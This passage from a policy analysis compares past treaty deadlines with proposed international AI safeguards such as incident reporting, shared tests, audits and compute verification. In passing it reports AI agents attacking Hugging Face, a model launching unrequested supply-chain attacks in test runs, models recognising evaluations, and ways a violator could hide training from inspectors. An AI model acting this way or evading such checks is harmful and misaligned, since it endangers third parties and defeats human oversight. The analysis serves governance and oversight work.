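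How close governments came to meeting the deadline depends on which of the two versions is used. In November 2026, they agreed to work on an instrument, a step that ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) described as opening formal negotiations. If the deadline was for launching talks, they came close to meeting it. But Guterres had asked for a finished treaty, and governments have not yet agreed even to negotiate one.

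Soon after the joint appeal of October 2023, the convention's parties told an expert group to keep discussing autonomous weapons until 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2023) suspected that the long mandate was meant to keep the issue away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and 164 had just supported a resolution on the subject. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that governments would need a new forum to meet the deadline. Governments kept the talks in Geneva, and the expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

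At the convention's review conference in mid-November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating rules for these weapons, and states argued about how long to allow. A clear majority supported a protocol by 2028 and a dozen states wanted one within a year, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The ICRC also wanted binding rules drafted within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States proposed five years, according to *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics.

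According to Løvold, at about 2 a.m. on the last night the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The session ended shortly before 5 a.m., Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reported, citing the Guardian.

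The 2028 date remained after almost everything originally attached to it was dropped. States now have two years to develop an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. Much like state A in the two-state example, the Geneva majority gave up what the other side disliked to get its signature. Russia would have lost nothing it valued by leaving without an agreement.

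Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", and it improves on that of the previous review conference. That conference, in December 2021, failed because of opposition from Russia, the United States and others, and sent the matter back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. Support for a treaty has also become firmer. The General Assembly's 2023 resolution mainly asked for a report on governments' views, while the one that 163 states supported in October 2026 called for negotiations. It is hard to know how much of this progress is due to Guterres's date, because the convention holds a review conference every five years and would have held one in 2026 anyway.

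Russia was one of several obstacles. Antena 3 lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Majority voting would probably have started treaty negotiations that night, but it would not have committed the countries that build most of these weapons to joining the treaty.

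### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners who want to seek a treaty outside the convention have a precedent in landmines. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ICRC's president also mentioned landmines during the Geneva conference. In May 1996, the convention's member states tightened its rules on mines but could not reach consensus on a ban. That October, Canada hosted about 50 governments that favoured one. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them all back to Ottawa to sign a treaty by December 1997, a date he had not cleared with them.

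Governments met Axworthy's deadline. Austria circulated a draft, and in June 1997, 97 governments endorsed a total ban. The final negotiations, in Oslo that September, lasted less than three weeks. A two-thirds majority could decide, so no government had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before it had to comply. The other governments refused and kept their text, but lost an important member when Washington did not sign. The majority in Geneva, by contrast, gave up most of its text and kept Russia in the process. On 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

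After it was signed, the treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in March 1999. It gave members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land. In the terms of the earlier formula, ratification (*R*) took about fifteen months and stockpile destruction (*L*) could take up to four more years, so the first members' deadline for destroying stockpiles was March 2003. That was more than six years after the original challenge, even though this was one of the fastest disarmament treaties ever negotiated.

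Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, the most substantial result of any case here. However, the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. A deadline can help willing states create a rule, but it cannot ensure that they stay committed to it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia.

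Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After talks in the convention failed again, 46 states declared in Oslo in February 2007 that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Governments adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, 94 of them signed it that December, and it entered into force in August 2010. The largest military powers again stayed out. Antena 3 says the consensus convention has produced no new law limiting weapons for 30 years. The protocol it adopted in 2003 deals with clearing explosives after a war.

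These successes are a good model for AI safeguards that are useful even if the leading AI powers stay out. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers whatever the United States decides. Shared incident reports for AI would work in much the same way, but a ban on dangerous behaviour by frontier models would not.

### The nuclear test ban

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty under a deadline and found a way around a veto. Talks began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In May 1995, at the meeting where they extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, that treaty's members agreed that the test-ban talks should finish no later than 1996. The deadline was part of a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to let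 the older treaty expire and expected the nuclear powers to deliver a test ban in return.

India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996. It objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for giving up their weapons, and that the treaty could not enter into force without India. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later. Governments had met their deadline for a text, which took about 32 months to negotiate and adopt.

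Thirty years later, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It cannot take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Supporters had got around one state's veto by moving the text to a different forum, but the text itself allowed any of the 44 states to stop the treaty from entering into force. The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications, which could come from any states.

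The drafters included the requirement because a test ban would achieve little without the countries able to test. An agreement on frontier models raises the same problem. Requiring both the United States and China to join before it takes effect would let either country delay it indefinitely, but an agreement that took effect without them might not cover the most capable models.

Even so, signatories started building the safeguards without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. They set up a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, and it picked up all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. But inspectors have no right to enter a country for on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. Similarly, national AI institutes that start work on their tests early would need legal authority or a company's consent to examine an unreleased model.

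### Pandemics and plastics

In December 2021, with Covid-19 still spreading, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began working on an agreement to prepare for pandemics. They set themselves a deadline of the World Health Assembly in May 2024, but missed it. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines in return for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, but richer countries with large pharmaceutical industries resisted firm obligations.

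The Assembly gave negotiators up to another year, and they used nearly all of it. They settled the text in April 2025, and the Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, had stopped taking part. The work took about 41 months in all.

The agreement left its hardest question, the details of its system for sharing pathogens, to an annex. Manufacturers that join the system are to make 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. When the Assembly adopted the agreement in 2025, it asked for the annex by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.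 Its adoption in 2025 therefore did not bind any country.

The Assembly missed the 2024 date for the agreement, but at the same session, on 1 June, it adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on disease outbreaks. Among other things, the amendments created a new alert level called a pandemic emergency. The same governments had worked on both texts with the same pandemic in mind, but the amendments were much narrower and added to a treaty that nearly every country had already accepted. They took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them, without waiting for ratifications. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, and it favours modest additions to an existing system over a new agreement.

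Negotiations on plastics went worse than those on pandemics. In March 2022, the UN Environment Assembly launched talks on a binding treaty against plastic pollution, aiming to finish by the end of 2024. The last planned session, in Busan, South Korea, ended in early December 2024 without an agreed text. An extra session in Geneva in August 2025 also failed. The chair resigned that October, and in February 2026 governments met for a day to elect a new one.

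The plastics negotiators had never agreed what the treaty was for. About 100 countries wanted it to limit how much plastic the world produces, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers wanted it to deal with waste. The draft rules of procedure allowed a vote if attempts at consensus failed, but some governments disputed that rule and negotiators never settled the dispute, so in practice the opponents of production limits could hold out. Extra time helped the pandemic negotiators close a gap over who would get what share, but after eight more months the plastics negotiators still disagreed about whether the treaty should limit production at all.

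### The International Energy Agency

A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, argues in IPS Journal that governments "know how to move quickly when they want". One of her examples is the International Energy Agency, which governments founded after the 1973 oil shock. Arab producers cut supplies that October, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The United States called a conference of large oil importers in February 1974. On 18 November, 16 countries signed the agreement that set out how the agency would work.

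The agreement took 13 months from the embargo and nine from the conference, without a public deadline. It required each member to keep emergency oil stocks equal to 60 days of net imports and to share supplies if a shortage reached 7%. Many decisions needed only a weighted majority. The countries applied the agreement provisionally from the day they signed it, before their parliaments had ratified it. France refused to join, and the others went ahead without it.

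The energy agency was easier to set up quickly because all its founders were oil importers that wanted protection from the same suppliers, and those suppliers took no part in the negotiations. Negotiations on AI are meant to include both the countries that would be protected and the countries that would have to accept limits, and the second group includes the most powerful states involved. The energy agency is good evidence that governments can create a working institution in about a year, but weaker evidence that they can create one to oversee their own leading companies.

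### The Seoul commitments

The only past deadline specifically for frontier AI was a voluntary one for companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company was to explain how it would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do at that level, including not developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

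By March 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories with a published framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so nine were new. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published between 3 and 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. This clustering is good evidence that the deadline affected when companies published, and probably that it led some of them to publish at all. The other eight signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, missed the deadline without any penalty.

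The documents were uneven. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, and it covered only future models. The company promised a revised version within three months and took six. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were stricter than the commitments, so low scores do not by themselves show that companies broke their promise. But almost none of the companies said what level of capability would make them pause development, although such conditions were the hardest thing they had agreed to write down.

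According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), the long-running AI100 study at Stanford University concluded in November 2026 that international talks on AI safety since 2023 had brought no progress, and that their declarations had neither legal force nor any effect on norms. That may be fair for declarations by governments. The companies' commitments had no legal force either, but nine companies wrote down safety policies that they had not published before, which outsiders can now criticise and compare.

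### Why some dates held

| Case | Who set the date, and what was due | Decision rule | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Guterres: a binding treaty by 2026 | Consensus of 128 parties | Missed; states have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument that may not bind | 12 years of talks so far |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada: a treaty ready to sign by December 1997 | Two-thirds majority among willing states | Met; in force in 1999 without several major powers | 14 months to signature |
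| Cluster munitions | 46 states: a treaty by the end of 2008 | Two-thirds majority among willing states | Met; in force in 2010 without several major powers | 15 months to a text |
| Nuclear test ban | Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: talks finished by 1996 | Consensus, then a vote in the General Assembly | Text on time; not in force | 32 months to a text |
| Pandemic Agreement | WHO members: an agreement by May 2024 | Consensus in the talks; the Assembly could vote | A year late, with a central annex left for later | 41 months to a text |
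| Plastics treaty | UN Environment Assembly: talks finished by the end of 2024 | Consensus in practice; voting disputed | Missed, and an extra session failed in August 2025 | No text after 41 months, when that session ended |
| International Energy Agency | No public date | Agreement among willing states | Working agency, without France | 13 months from the embargo |
| Seoul commitments | AI companies: safety frameworks by February 2025 | None; each company acted alone | 12 of 20 had published by March 2025 | Nine months |

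No government on this list produced a new international agreement within a year of starting. The quickest agreements took 13 to 15 months, and in each case the states that objected did not join. Guterres has given all UN members 12 months. The voluntary form of his framework should save time, and officials can draw on years of earlier AI summits. The Seoul frameworks came out faster, but they did not require anybody to agree on a common text.

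Agreeing on the purpose in advance seems to have helped most. Everyone who went to Oslo in 1997 had already accepted a total ban on landmines, so the deadline was needed only to organise the remaining work. Delegates in Geneva, by contrast, were still inventing the type of document on the last afternoon. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was when the term appeared on the screen. On this evidence, common terminology and incident reports for AI have a fair chance of being ready by a near date, because few governments object to their purpose. Independent oversight looks more like the limits on plastic production, because some governments doubt it should exist.

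Being able to go ahead without objectors also helped in most of the successful cases. It helps less when the objectors are those whose participation matters most, and objectors can reappear later. IPS Journal gives the example of the global minimum tax on companies that governments agreed in 2021, which in the writer's view unravelled when the United States withdrew in 2025. Governments that proceed on AI without Washington or Beijing would have to decide at the start which safeguards would still do some good. Macron's condition on market access is one way to reach companies in countries that stay out.

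Shocks have a more mixed record. Oil importers signed while the damage to their economies was still obvious. The pandemic was far deadlier, but the negotiators' first deadline fell more than four years after it began, when many governments had turned to other concerns. Visible harm also does little to persuade a state that benefits from its cause. Drone strikes, some by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites, but Russia did not change its position in Geneva. The attack on Hugging Face in July shocked the AI industry but did governments almost no harm, and four months later they went to Bridgetown without planning to negotiate.

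Almost none of the cases had a penalty for missing the date, so they cannot show how well penalties work. The oil shock came closest, because delay left the importers exposed to another embargo. The nuclear powers risked losing the trust of the states that had just extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the AI companies risked bad publicity at a summit. Governments can also postpone deadlines set in law, as the EU did for duties under its AI Act. Penalties may matter more once an agreement exists. In a 2022 review of 224 studies, Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. An enforcement mechanism was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve the result.

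These eight cases cannot give a success rate because they were chosen for being well known or for resembling the AI proposals. Routine deadlines that officials met or quietly dropped are largely forgotten, so they are missing here. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties had both an agreed purpose and a way around objectors, so these cases cannot show which was decisive. Governments may also choose a near date because they already expect to succeed, in which case the date would be more a sign of progress than a cause of it.

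Systematic studies avoid some of these problems, though they cover other kinds of negotiation. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks took longer when more countries took part. If the same is true of AI, Guterres set one of the shortest deadlines for a group that would be among the slowest to reach agreement.

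Pinfari's *Time to Agree* (2011) studies time pressure by comparing 68 rounds of peace negotiations in post-Cold War territorial conflicts. Time pressure was associated with broad agreements under some conditions, but durable settlements appeared only where the pressure was low or absent. Pressure did the most harm when there were many issues and the decisions were complex. Mediators may push hardest in conflicts that are already difficult, which would make deadlines look worse than they are. Peace settlements also have to hold between armed enemies, unlike testing standards. Still, the finding is a reason to limit a one-year deadline to a few simple tasks and to give a new oversight body more time.

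## Whether safeguards could be ready and accepted within a year

Some of the AI safeguards that Guterres listed at Bridgetown could be working by November 2027, but others could not be, however hard governments tried. Officials can draft a form for reporting AI incidents in a few months, but checking how another country uses its AI chips requires equipment that engineers have not yet built. Governments also have to accept the safeguards, and the two that matter most have so far preferred to deal directly with each other.

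### Shared terms and incident reports

Incident reporting would take the least time to prepare because officials have already drafted much of what it needs. The OECD published definitions of AI incidents in 2024 and a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in February 2025. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. A California law in force since January 2026 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

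Governments still have not agreed on what to report. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September has the same problem. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Near misses are harder to collect, because a company that reports one admits to a mistake nobody else may have noticed. American aviation authorities dealt with this by offering pilots confidentiality and some protection from penalties, and AI reporting would probably need a similar offer.

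A company also can't report what it doesn't know. OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. If a five-day limit had started then, the company's report could have arrived as late as 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended. A report could still have helped other laboratories find the same weakness in their own tests, though it would not have stopped the attack.

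### Common tests

Two countries can compare test results only if they use the same tasks and run the model the same way. They also have to keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. A network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, but not China. Its institutes have since run joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025, largely to compare their methods.

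Small choices of method can change a result a great deal. In the British tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attack in five runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.292)⁵ ≈ 82%.

One institute might report the share of runs with an attack, and another might report whether an attack ever happened. Both would be honest, but a minister would get a very different impression of the model depending on which report they read.

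The institutes could probably agree within a year on how to run and report tests for one or two dangers. Hacking is the obvious candidate because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Agreeing on a test that a model must pass before release would take longer, partly because models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A formal technical standard would take longer still, as the European Union found.

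### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The same rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, were due to apply a year later. Providers would have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

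The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume that it has met the duty. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself what counts as, for example, an adequate level of accuracy, and the regulator may later disagree.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that deadline. Their committees work by consensus among experts who mostly have other jobs, and they had to turn the protection of fundamental rights into requirements an engineer can check, which was new to many of them. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted emergency measures to shorten their procedures. The Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several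 governments were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had already called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, also called for a delay to the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one.

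Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would apply six months after it confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For products, they would apply twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept the two final dates but dropped the conditional start, since companies could not plan around a date that depended on a future Commission decision. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

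Supporters of the delay argued that companies would otherwise pay for compliance twice, first by guessing what the standards would require and again when the standards arrived. They said small firms without large legal departments would suffer most. Critics replied that people judged by these systems would go without protection for another sixteen months. More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions attacked the wider legislative package as a historic rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some simplification but asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency. Critics also had a good argument based on the Act itself, which largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their makers later change them significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems avoid the rules,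 perhaps for years.

Both sides had a point, but lawmakers had already made the mistake of fixing a date for duties that depended on unwritten standards. The EU had binding law, paid officials and more than three years between requesting the standards and needing them, and they still were not ready in time. A UN framework that relied on new formal standards could not be working within a year.

Another part of the same Act went much better. Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI in a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. They finished about ten weeks late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The experts could settle disputes themselves instead of waiting for consensus, and much of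 the safety chapter built on what leading companies already did. If governments gave a small group of experts the same freedom, the group could plausibly draft Guterres's framework by November 2027.

### Access for independent evaluators

Evaluators need permission to examine a model before its release, a secure place to work and the freedom to publish what they find. For now, they mostly depend on developers' goodwill. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) notes that national safety institutes obtain models through voluntary arrangements with developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which also depended on a voluntary arrangement, was published with heavy redactions.

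The EU has a stronger legal basis. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market and fine a company that refuses. Few other governments have an equivalent power. Even those that do would need staff able to use it, and the laboratories offer the same people much higher salaries.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit to continuous checks that should hold up against deliberate deception. It recommends the lowest level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and leaves the top two for further research. An agreement about audits in 2027 would therefore have to start with fairly modest audits.

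The UN's scientific panel on AI gives some idea of how long a new international overseer would take to set up. World leaders agreed to create the panel in September 2024. The General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026, 22 months after leaders agreed to create it. The panel assesses research and doesn't need access to laboratories, so a body that examined unreleased models would probably take longer.

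Governments could agree much sooner on what makes an evaluator independent. They could set out in a framework who pays the evaluator, how long it has access to the model, and whether the company may remove findings from the evaluator's report. National institutes could then apply those rules without waiting for a new UN body, although in most countries they would still need the company's consent.

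### Agreed thresholds

In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised in Seoul to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit ended without any. Companies have written their own thresholds, but OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking binds only OpenAI, and another laboratory may set a different one.

To agree on a capability threshold, governments need a test that measures the capability and some evidence about how much of it is dangerous. For most dangers, they have neither. Experts could not even agree whether Anthropic had crossed a capability threshold that the company itself had defined.

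Lawmakers have meanwhile used computing power as a proxy for what a model can do. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law covers developers that use more than 10²⁶. Developers can calculate their totals before training ends, and countries could adopt a common threshold within months. But training compute is an increasingly poor guide to a model's capabilities. That is tolerable when developers who exceed the threshold only have to file a report, but less so when they have to stop work.

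### Verifying limits on training

The hardest safeguard to have ready is a limit on training or using AI that rival countries can check. If governments agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless independent evaluators had approved the safety plan, verification would begin with declarations. Each country would list its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, the companies that use them, and any planned training runs near the limit.

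Inspectors would then look for anything missing from the list. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the declared totals. Satellites can spot large data centres from their cooling equipment and power connections. The size of a hidden site matters because computing power limits how fast it can train a model:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds.

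A standard 2023 AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips do useful work 40% of the time, 100,000 of them reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, but they draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and that is difficult to hide. A site with 10,000 chips takes about 290 days but needs only 14 megawatts. Someone breaking the rules therefore has a better chance of escaping notice by using fewer chips for longer, and newer chips make the hidden site smaller.

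At declared sites, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots match. They would not have to check every chip. If a share *f* of the chips took part in secret training and inspectors examined *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one would be

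1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of a site's chips are used to cheat, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. If only 0.1% are, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that a snapshot reliably reveals cheating on the chip that saved it. It also covers only chips on the list, so inspectors still need to have found all the large sites.

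Inspectors could still miss chips spread over many small sites, or a copy of a model that somebody had carried away on a disk. They could not see a research idea that lets a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power. They would also struggle to tell a model serving customers from one generating practice answers for its own further training, because both involve running the model on a large scale. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would let foreign inspectors read the code of its country's leading laboratories, so the checks have to show whether a rule was broken without revealing much else.

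*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI: security features inside the chips, two types of monitoring device attached to them, and three approaches that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If one failed, the others might still catch a violation. The paper concluded that states could "eventually" verify such rules this way, but that engineers had yet to build some of the technology or test it against determined cheats.

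No government can count on having such a system by November 2027. Even if the devices existed, each side would want to take them apart to check for the other's spyware before installing them on its best computers. Declarations could start sooner, and governments could fund the missing research now, as they began building the nuclear test-ban network before that treaty was in force.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

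The United States and China have spent most of 2026 talking about AI risks but published very little. In May, Beijing confirmed that the two would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). They had held their first by 24 September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). That week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel.

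The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence" and claims that Xi agreed to use the term, which Trump wants in all US documents. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is otherwise almost identical but says "AI" throughout. Two governments can publish separate versions, but a UN framework needs a single text, so its parties would first have to agree on what to call the technology.

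Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move two Chinese ministries opposed.

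Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

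Trump's preferred model at home is the White House Accord, which he signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes it as an agreement to self-police. Still, companies that have accepted an auditor in the United States will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable elsewhere, and a UN framework could build on the accord by setting minimum rules for the auditor's independence.

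An international overseer would be harder to agree on. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, though he told the Shenzhen summit that "we have to watch it". China talks more warmly about the UN and in 2025 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but it has not offered to open its laboratories to inspectors. It would probably also resist limits on open release, because Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights and Beijing uses this to win influence abroad.

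Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in America's lead. Trump could be willing to accept shared definitions and incident alerts, which resemble what the two countries have already agreed to discuss, but he is unlikely to accept independent oversight within a year. Even a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which the two countries' armed forces have discussed since the 1990s, remained unfinished in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

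### Making tests a condition of sale

Other countries could act without the two AI powers by refusing to buy untested models. Macron's proposed condition on market access, reported by dpa-AFX, is one version of this. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a more specific plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They want the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and others to require testing before deployment and independent audits for access to their combined markets. The same countries could share test facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

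The size of a bloc's market matters because a test costs a developer about the same however large that market is. Suppose that a model would earn $10 billion a year in profit worldwide, that the required tests cost $50 million, and that they delay sales in the participating countries by two months. A bloc with 20% of the market would be worth $2 billion a year. The developer would lose about $333 million of that to the delay and $50 million to the tests, so it would still profit by complying. It would not sell in a bloc with less than about 0.6% of the market, so Barbados has little leverage on its own.

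Companies don't always comply even when the market is large. In 2024, Meta chose not to release a new model that could process images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. When a company withholds a product, European firms have to manage without it while their competitors elsewhere use it. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs, and the EU, which depends on American cloud services, would have to decide whether its tests were worth the dispute. But most of the large developers signed the EU's code of practice, which suggests that they would rather accept moderate conditions than lose the European market.

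A condition of sale works best on models that companies sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so a test required before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Governments could partly address this by requiring any company that wants to sell in their markets to isolate its internal tests properly and report accidents. They have less control over published weights, since anyone can download a model even if its developer has no office in the country and doesn't want to sell there.

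The EU could use the law it already has, but most of the other countries would need new legislation. The participating governments would also have to recognise one another's tests, or developers would face different tests in each country. By November 2027 the governments could reasonably announce common conditions and begin trying out the tests, but enforcing the conditions across the bloc would take longer.

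### Whose risks a quick text would cover

Countries with safety institutes will arrive at the negotiations with tests and definitions already written, while many others will have nothing comparable. Diplomats in a hurry will work from what is already written. Orembo objects that these tests and definitions concentrate on what frontier models can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make biological weapons. She accepts that such risks deserve attention, but many of the harms she sees in Africa come from how institutions use ordinary AI.

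A credit-scoring system may deny loans to informal workers, or an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. The UN scientific panel described translation systems that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still make that mistake in a language its testers didn't speak. Orembo also points out that transparency reports only help where courts, regulators or journalists can act on them.

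At the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. Gill's figures show the same imbalance in incident response teams, with 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so even if no country has more than one team, roughly three quarters have none. Many governments that received a UN incident form would therefore have nobody assigned to fill it in.

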